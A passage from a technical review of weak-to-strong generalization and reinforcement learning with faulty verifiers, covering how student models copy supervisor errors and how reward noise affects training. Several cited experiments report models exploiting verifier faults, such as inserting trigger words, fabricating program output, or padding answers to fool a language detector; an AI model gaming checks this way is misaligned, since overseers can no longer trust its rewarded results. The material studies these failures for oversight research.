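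The paper gives two examples in which the gain is smaller. In the first, the target has a small, complex part that is beyond the teacher's capacity. The student never learns that part from the teacher's labels, so it improves on the teacher by a constant factor at most. In the second, the teacher can learn both parts of the target, but by the time the student has learned the complex part, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors on the simple part. The student's error is then proportional to the teacher's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. A search that is too shallow for some positions probably resembles the first example, so the quadratic formula is a poor guide to how much a student could gain on those positions.

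The cause of the teacher's weakness matters as well as its size. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. Their teachers had three settings: the number of training examples, the number of random features, and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. If the teacher's settings are already the best for its data, the student's error cannot fall faster than the teacher's. If the teacher is badly tuned and most of its error comes from fitting noise, a student with well-chosen settings can always improve faster than the teacher. In some cases the student reaches the best possible rate even though the teacher's error never falls to zero, however much data it gets.

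This is consistent with the quadratic result, in which the teacher has unlimited data but too few units to use it fully. But an experimenter who weakens a teacher by tuning it badly may see a large gain that comes mostly from the student undoing the bad tuning.

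## When does a student copy its supervisor's mistakes instead of doing the intended task?

Imitating the supervisor fits all of its labels, while doing the intended task fits only the correct ones. If a student learns the task anyway, it does so because of what it had already learned and which patterns are easiest for it to learn.

### Measuring how much a student copies

Overall accuracy can hide copying. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Students A and B, both trained by this supervisor on other questions, then answer the same 1,000.

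| | A agrees | A disagrees | B agrees | B disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (800) | 790 | 10 | 670 | 130 |
| Supervisor wrong (200) | 170 | 30 | 50 | 150 |

On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Both students therefore answer 820 questions correctly (790 + 30 for A, 670 + 150 for B), which gives them the same accuracy and PGR. But A repeats 85% of the supervisor's mistakes, and B repeats 25%. On a harder test where the supervisor got half the questions wrong, A would be right 57% of the time and B 79%, if each agreed with the supervisor's right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

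The overall agreement rate is a quick check for copying. A student that repeated none of this supervisor's mistakes could agree with it on at most 80% of the questions, so A, which agrees on 96%, must share many of them. Low agreement doesn't rule out copying, since B agrees on only 72% and still shares 50 mistakes.

A student can share a mistake with its supervisor without copying it, since a question may be so hard that the student would have got it wrong even after training on perfect labels. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens from the version of the student trained on ground truth. If that version gets 20% of the same 200 questions wrong, only about 5 points of B's 25% are likely to be copying. Choosing the same wrong chess move as the supervisor is much stronger evidence of copying than sharing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, because a chess player usually has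 many legal moves.

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments. On language tasks, chess puzzles and preferences, agreement after plain fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some mistakes. The confidence term described earlier reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student then agreed with the ground truth more often than with the labels it had trained on.

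Copying tends to come late in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell, well before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The students saw each example at most once, so they were probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising repeated examples, which is how networks usually overfit.

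Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Human mistakes may be easier for pretrained models to fit.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give real figures to compare with the invented table. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on ground truth, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore repeated about 28% of the mistakes it could have avoided. These students were trained with a confidence term, so plain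 fine-tuning would probably have caused more copying.

Following the supervisor also had benefits. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ground-truth version got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ground-truth version was right would have scored 89.2% on average, compared with 86.3% for the ground-truth version. The ground-truth version's score, or strong ceiling, is therefore not a true upper limit, and a student that ignored its supervisor would lose some correct answers.

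### Making the mistakes easier or harder to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether ease of copying matters by keeping the student the same and changing the supervisor's mistakes. Comparing small students with large ones doesn't show this, because larger students also know more about the task.

One experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. A mid-sized language model turned each question into a long list of numbers, called features. The student and supervisor were both linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The student used all the features, but the supervisor used only the first k, so the student could copy it perfectly by setting its weights on the rest to zero. The researchers trained each supervisor on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and had it label another 13,000 for the student.

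They compared three kinds of labels.

- **The restricted classifier's own labels.** The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right, though not always, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.
- **True labels with random flips.** The researchers flipped enough labels to match the accuracy of each restricted classifier. The students became much more accurate than these labels, because they could not predict the flips.
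- **A mixture.** The researchers took the labels of the classifier with 300 features and added various amounts of random noise. The students ended up close to the accuracy of that classifier without the noise.

In the mixture, the students removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. PGR can make this look like success. Suppose a restricted classifier is right 75% of the time, and an experimenter flips 20% of its labels at random, leaving 65% of them right. A student that only undoes the flips returns to 75%. If the ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 0.5, even though it has corrected none of the classifier's own mistakes. The same could happen with a game program that sometimes picks a random move. To avoid this, an experimenter should compare the student with the noise-free supervisor.

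Adding noise to the supervisor's labels doesn't seem to help either. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to a small language model's labels, the students copied the model less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

The next experiment compared six sets of labels with the same error rate on several language tasks. One set came from a small language model. The researchers made the other five by flipping some of the true labels until the accuracy matched the small model's.

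| Where the wrong labels fall | What a student must learn in order to copy them |
|---|---|
| Questions that the small model gets wrong | The small model's habits |
| Random questions | Nothing that it could predict |
| The longest questions | To reverse its answer if the question is long |
| The shortest questions | To reverse its answer if the question is short |
| Questions on which the ground-truth version of the student is least confident | To reverse its answer when it is unsure |
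| Questions that the ground-truth version gets right most confidently | To reverse its answer when it is most sure |

The students' performance varied widely across the six sets of labels, although the sets were equally accurate. With the small model's labels, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn the mistakes. The confidence term reduced this decline. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

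Most of these artificial errors reverse the right answer, whereas a weak supervisor that cannot do the task gives its own wrong answer. To copy the supervisor that is wrong on long questions, the student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it, so it learns the task as well as the exception. The errors placed where the student is least confident are the most like those of a truncated search, which makes its mistakes on the hardest positions.

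In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the small model's answer to every prompt as the speaker's opinion (for example, "I think this is incorrect"), followed by a request for the student's view. Compared with the original tasks, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The confidence term still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much that its average is hardly distinguishable from zero.

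This is good evidence that ease of copying matters in itself, because the labels, their mistakes and the student's knowledge were the same as before. But the case is extreme, because the student only had to read the supervisor's answer from the prompt. A model that copies a person has to predict the answer from the question, which is harder, so a PGR near zero is probably a lower limit on the PGR to expect from a model that is good at predicting people.

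### What the student already knows

A student can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes only if it has some competing idea of what the labels mean. Researchers call a concept salient to a model if the model represents it prominently and readily uses it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training a model without outside labels, and tests it on a concept that is not salient by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentions the word "sun". The method failed because nothing in the model's existing idea of a good poem involves mentioning the sun.

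A student trained on weak labels could learn this arbitrary preference, but it would have no independent reason to think any particular label was a mistake. This is a drawback of testing on a newly invented game, because a student that copies mistakes there might still resist them in a familiar game, where it has knowledge that could help it correct its supervisor.

Making the task more salient seems to help. Burns and colleagues first trained their students to predict the text in the preference dataset, without showing them which responses people preferred. This extra step raised PGR after fine-tuning on the weak labels by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

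The opposite problem arises when some other feature is more salient than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with such features to test methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions to improve answers to hard ones. None worked reliably, and combining them helped only partly. They argue that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they used datasets without such features.

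A supervisor can also pass on a misleading association. For example, a classifier that has seen mostly cows on grass may label animals by their background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors and students whose data contained too few examples from a minority group, such as cows on sand. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about after the first round of training consistently improved its results, and nobody had to label which examples belonged to the minority.

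Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result about what a student has to contribute. In their simplest model, supervisor and student are both linear rules, trained with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and its best penalty is

λ* = σ² · d / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. With 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a variance of 1, this is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller penalty has fitted some of the noise, and a student can often remove part of it. A supervisor with a penalty of 0.25 or more has little noise left to remove, and its main fault is that it understates the true pattern. A student with the same kind of penalty can never beat it.

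The student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if pretraining gave the student something extra. Moniri and Hassani model this as a lighter penalty on patterns that resemble the true rule. If the resemblance is close enough, the student can recover part of what the supervisor left out.

They also analyse small neural networks on a task with an easy part and a hard part. Their example is conversing in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary (the easy part) and logical reasoning (the hard part). The supervisor learns only the vocabulary. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining, so it can learn the vocabulary from the supervisor and combine the two. The proof covers a single training step, and the researchers warn that training for too long on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the reasoning.

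### Predicting copying from the similarity of errors

If the student's own knowledge is what protects it, students should gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Goel and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar each supervisor and student were before the student trained on the weak labels. Raw agreement would be misleading, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, their measure reduces to

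similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

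Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the student gained more accuracy where it was less similar to its supervisor (correlation −0.85). Most of this relationship reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. Controlling for that gap reduces the correlation to −0.35, which is modest but statistically significant.

The correlation doesn't show that dissimilar errors cause the improvement. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which is hard with a language model. The test would be easier with a programmatic supervisor, because the experimenter could move its errors to different questions without changing the number of errors.

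Similarity between the student and its supervisor before training also only partly predicts copying. In the experiment with restricted classifiers, the student copied its supervisor because copying was easy to learn, regardless of the mistakes the student would have made on its own.

### Choosing which supervisors and labels to trust

A linear student inherits only the errors that it can represent and filters out the rest, as Li and Cai showed. In the simplest case,

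supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

where A is the error that the student would have after training on true labels. A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a better student. Suppose A is 1. One supervisor has an average squared error of 4, and the student inherits 3 of it, so the student's error is 4. Another has an error of 9, but the student inherits only 1, so its error is 2.

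In simulations, Li and Cai ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Accuracy was therefore a fairly poor guide to value in the structured case, which resembles a rule-based supervisor. They did not test language models, and it is still an open question whether accuracy is as poor a guide in practice.

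Experimenters cannot tell which supervisor is better from unlabelled questions alone, however many they have. Comparing supervisors shows where they disagree but not which mistakes they share. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical questions, supervisor labels and trained students but different hidden true labels. The student does better than a particular supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Some true labels are therefore necessary, but the number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors there are to choose between, not on the size of the student. With a programmatic supervisor, the experimenter can compute the true labels and directly measure how much of the student's error is inherited from the supervisor.

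Another approach keeps one supervisor and discards its doubtful labels. *Trust Functions*, by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, does this with a learned filter and tests it on chess puzzles from Lichess. The supervisors were the smallest Qwen3 and OLMo2 models. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Student | Supervisor | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted labels only | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
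| Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The larger Qwen student almost reached its ceiling even without the filter, although its supervisor solved only 7% of the puzzles, so it evidently copied few of the supervisor's mistakes. The OLMo2 supervisor was four times as accurate, but its 13-billion-parameter student had a PGR of only 0.38 without the filter and 0.50 with it. The supervisor's accuracy alone is again a poor guide to how much the student recovers.

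With Qwen, about 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct, and the filter favoured easier puzzles. When the 14-billion-parameter student trained on the same puzzles with every label corrected, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the trusted labels. The student therefore beat the usual ceiling mainly because it trained on a better selection of puzzles. The puzzles' difficulty doesn't explain the advantage at this size, since training on a random selection with the same spread of difficulty led to a score of only 35.9%.

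Repeating the process helped further. Each Qwen student supervised the next larger one, and the 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain solved 48.2%.

The filter must learn from a set of correctly labelled puzzles, and it works much less well when the task changes format. It also cannot work in the same way with a search program, which has no internal activations to read. An experimenter might instead use signs of uncertainty in the search, such as a small difference between the scores of the two best moves, or a preferred move that changes as the search goes deeper. But an accurate filter would discard most of the labels on deep positions, because the search makes its mistakes there. The student would then train mostly on easy positions, and in experiments by Burns and colleagues, training on easy chess puzzles did not help student models with the hardest ones.

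### Whether a student that copies still knows the answer

A student that gives its supervisor's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied this with programmed mistakes. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. They wrote rules for 12 datasets and applied each to eight pretrained models, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. These are four of the rules:

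| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of the prime meridian |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

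The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise correct answers. They trained the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth.

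In a harder test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Probes that predicted Bob's own answers had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, while probes trained on true labels for Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, closing about 75% of that gap. In most of these models, then, fine-tuning changed the answer without removing information about the correct one.

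Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, although it was not trained on any wrong answers. Such a detector could show that a model was no longer trying to answer truthfully, but it could not supply the right answer.

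Some faulty rules were hard for the models to learn. On the capitals dataset, activations from Bob's prompts predicted the truth almost as well as those from Alice's, so the models had barely learned to confuse capitals with large cities. A rule that is easy to state may be hard for a model to copy, so experimenters need to check whether models can learn it.

Unlike the student of a weak supervisor, these models saw correct labels in Alice's prompts throughout fine-tuning, which may have kept their knowledge of the truth easy to find. Burns and colleagues report a similar result for models fine-tuned on weak labels alone. A linear classifier trained with true labels on these models' activations was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a classifier on the original model's activations and 82% for a model fine-tuned on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore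 made the truth easier to read from the activations with the help of true labels, even though the students' own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

### Would a student copy a truncated search?

No published test answers this question, so any answer must be inferred from other kinds of supervisor. A truncated search makes mistakes that follow from its depth and scoring rule, so they do not average out as random errors do. A student is probably more likely to copy these mistakes if it can represent the rule behind them, and less likely if it can identify better moves itself.

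A student could easily learn to capture material like a one-move search that counts pieces, much as the linear students learned to imitate the restricted classifiers. A three-move search with the same scoring rule may compare more than 40,000 final positions. A student that answers immediately cannot repeat that calculation, so it may be unable to predict some of the search's mistakes. But it doesn't need the calculation to predict many of the moves. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues learned to approximate a much stronger search without searching, and a preference for captures might alone predict many of a shallow search's mistakes.

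Raising the search depth therefore probably makes the supervisor's mistakes both rarer and harder to copy. If students copied less from a five-move search than from a one-move search, an experimenter could not tell whether this was because the supervisor was more accurate or because its rule was more complex.

The student's ability matters most on deep positions. A supervisor that stops searching too early misses part of the problem, somewhat like the supervisor with too strong a penalty, so its labels contain little that would help a student correct them. A student that learned to recognise a slow attack in pretraining might still choose the right move, while one that didn't might copy the supervisor or make a different mistake. An experimenter should count these two kinds of mistake separately, since only repeating the supervisor's move is evidence of copying.

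A direct test would compare three sets of labels for the same positions, all with the same accuracy:

1. the moves chosen by a depth-limited search;
2. the same labels, but with each wrong move replaced by a different wrong move chosen at random;
3. correct moves with random errors spread evenly over all positions.

The search's labels and the replaced labels are wrong on exactly the same positions, so a difference between the students trained on them would show the effect of making the wrong moves predictable. Comparing the student trained on the replaced labels with the one trained on evenly spread errors would show how much harm comes from concentrating the mistakes on deep positions. If students copy the search, the student trained on its labels should choose its wrong moves more often than the other two do, especially on positions that none of them saw in training.

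## What happens when a faulty checker gives rewards instead of answers?

A verifier grades the student's own answers instead of supplying labels. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train language models on mathematics and code, uses this kind of grading. The verifier might compare a final number with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests.

Most of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization or a close variant. One training step works as follows:

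1. The student writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the student so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

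If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the verifier also accepts a wrong answer, all three accepted answers have an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question.

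A set of labels contains all its errors before training starts. With rewards, the student produces the answers that the verifier checks, so the error rate can change even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any answer that includes the word "therefore", and 2% of the student's wrong answers include it. A test before training would find a false positive rate of 2%. But these answers get high advantages, so the student starts to use the word more. Once 90% of its wrong answers include it, the false positive rate is 90%. The rate can rise in the same way for a checker that inspects only the start of a sorted list.

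The student can also learn to avoid false negatives. If the verifier rejects right answers written as fractions, the student can switch to decimals. An error that occurs only on outputs the student never writes has no effect on training.

### The theory of random errors

The student can't seek out or avoid random errors, which makes them easier to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training with group-normalised rewards. Their analysis depends mainly on a quantity called Youden's index:

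J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

This is the same as the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1. In the simplest version of the theory, p is the probability that the student answers a particular question wrongly, and it changes during training at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

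Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards when a share p of the answers is wrong. Everything on the right except J is positive while the student gives some answers of each kind, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
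- If J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero.

In theory, then, even a verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers is useful if it accepts 70% of right ones.

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, so J = 0.5, and the student is wrong 60% of the time. The verifier accepts 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 40% of all answers. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. A right answer has an average advantage of (0.7 − 0.4)/0.49 = +0.61, and a wrong one has (0.2 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.41. The difference is 1.02, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier, so at this point the student improves half as fast.

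Rad and colleagues conclude that a verifier with J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one, and that noise changes how fast the student learns but not where it ends up. By their equation, however, the slowdown grows as the student improves. Going from 60% wrong answers to 10% would take about 2.4 times as long with this verifier as with a perfect one, and reaching 1% would take about five times as long. When nearly every answer is right, most of the differences in reward come from false rejections, and the student learns nothing from those.

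The theory assumes that the error rates don't depend on what the student writes, that each update is small, and that results in a small group of answers are close to the average over many. The student must also answer correctly some of the time, because at p = 1 there are no right answers to reinforce and the equation gives no change. The equation also leaves out a common penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. With this penalty, training settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing progress.

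### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran each solution against the tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt. The results are averages of five runs.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
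|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The claim about the final outcome is untested because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when all the noisy students were still behind the clean one.

The two verifiers with J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. This fits the equation for a student that starts out mostly wrong. On a problem the student gets wrong 87% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of its answers, all of them right. A verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%, most of them wrong, so acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right. According to the equation, the student should initially learn more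 than twice as fast from the first verifier. The measured advantage was smaller, perhaps because each group had only eight answers. At a 4% acceptance rate, nearly three-quarters of such groups would contain no accepted answers.

J doesn't capture how errors are grouped. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared four patterns of noise on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The student wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. Every pattern flipped 10% of the test results, but the patterns differed in which results flipped together. The table gives the best score during training, measured with the true tests on 90 other problems.

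| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one program | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Nothing (each result flips separately) | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors shared by a whole group of programs lower performance by about 1 point at most, while errors in individual programs lower it by 3 to 5. Many of these figures come from only one or two runs. Shared errors probably do less harm because the student learns from differences within a group. If all 16 programs are right, flipping every result leaves them equal, and the student learns nothing false. If each program's results instead have a separate 10% chance of flipping, about four in five such groups will contain a false difference. These false differences average out over many updates, but they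 make each update less reliable.

Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of noise, but only for the mildest pattern, in which everything in a group flips together. Without noise, Qwen3 8B averaged 89.0 over two late evaluations. It stayed within about 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%, lost 2.0 points at 30% and lost 8.4 at 40%. At 50% it averaged 35.5, and runs varied enormously. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

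The paper's title is therefore too broad. Applying 10% noise to individual programs did more damage than applying 30% noise to whole groups. The verifier's errors were also randomly redrawn each time a problem came up, so it did not consistently misjudge the same problems. And the training kept an accurate penalty for answers without code, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish a program within the length limit.

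Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, that models can learn despite heavy noise. They flipped the rewards for whole questions, which resembles Plesner and colleagues' mildest pattern. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level (J = 0.4), so a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

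### Correcting for known error rates

If the experimenter knows a verifier's error rates, a simple calculation can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong answer averages 0, just as with a perfect verifier. The correction makes rewards vary more, especially when J is small. A second version needs only the false negative rate and was less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates. In mathematics experiments with these error rates, both versions brought students close to the results of training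 with true rewards.

Cai and colleagues also tried a verifier whose errors depended on the format of the answer. It accepted 20% of wrong answers whatever their format. It rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats, but 45% in risky ones, such as decimals or answers outside the expected box. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards. The theory doesn't predict this loss, since J was at least 0.35 for every format. Unlike in the theory, the same solution to the same problem always received the same verdict, so errors could not average out over repeated attempts.

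With the corrections, the average rose to between 31% and 32%, even though they assume constant error rates. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some of the gain may come from how the corrections were applied rather than from knowing the error rates. The usual group normalisation would cancel the corrections, so Cai and colleagues inserted them directly into the update.

### When the answer key is wrong

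A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time. The verifier rejects every right answer to that question and accepts one particular wrong answer. The false negative rate there is 100%, so J cannot be above zero for that question, even if its average across questions is high.

Shao and colleagues had earlier reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original comparison had missed that two expressions were equal. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests after training on these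 problems than after training on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The wrong keys came from the same model's mistakes, so the student often gave the answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. As a result, its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. When the researchers replaced the keys with random numbers, which a student would rarely produce by chance, performance fell below that of the untrained model.

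Natural human errors had a similar effect. In a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 62% of the 600 examples reviewed needed correction. Five models trained on the original version were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected version.

Zhu and Kang object to the random flips used by Lv and colleagues, saying that practical verifiers usually follow fixed rules. They also found that several methods for handling noise, including the second correction of Cai and colleagues, helped little. Gupta and Joshi argue that these studies mostly don't conflict, because random flips and wrong keys based on a model's own mistakes are different kinds of error. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the loss with format-dependent errors.

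The choice of test also matters, because a test the model has already seen can make the verifier seem unimportant. Gupta and Joshi describe a dispute over experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true ones. The model had probably seen the test before, since it could reconstruct the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse. Using freshly generated problems reduces the risk of being misled in this way.

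### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing in this literature to a programmatic weak supervisor. Their students had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new problems for every training step, along with the correct answers. The researchers then deliberately introduced a fault into this perfect verifier and tracked both the reward it gave and the student's true accuracy.

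Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were right on a separate set of 500 problems.

| Verifier's fault | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
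| Rejects right answers that use a common formula style | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the student learns more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it improves and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, its accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. The "delay" label doesn't fit OLMo's result with random false negatives well, since it was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

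Systematic false negatives did little harm because the student could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejected all answers to a category of questions, no change in style would help, and the student would learn nothing about that category.

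When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, which explains the plateau. Nearly every answer in a group then had the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and training did little to make the student more exact.

The same kind of fault led to very different results with the two trigger words. With "Certainly", the student opened its answer with the word and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that did not work. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054.

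### Whether the rewarded habit helps

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated using the perfect verifier. Suppose half the answers in every group are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three-quarters of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than average.

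They trained OLMo in about 60 runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs are typical. "Initial frequency" is the share of answers that contained the phrase before training, and the last column is the true accuracy the run reached.

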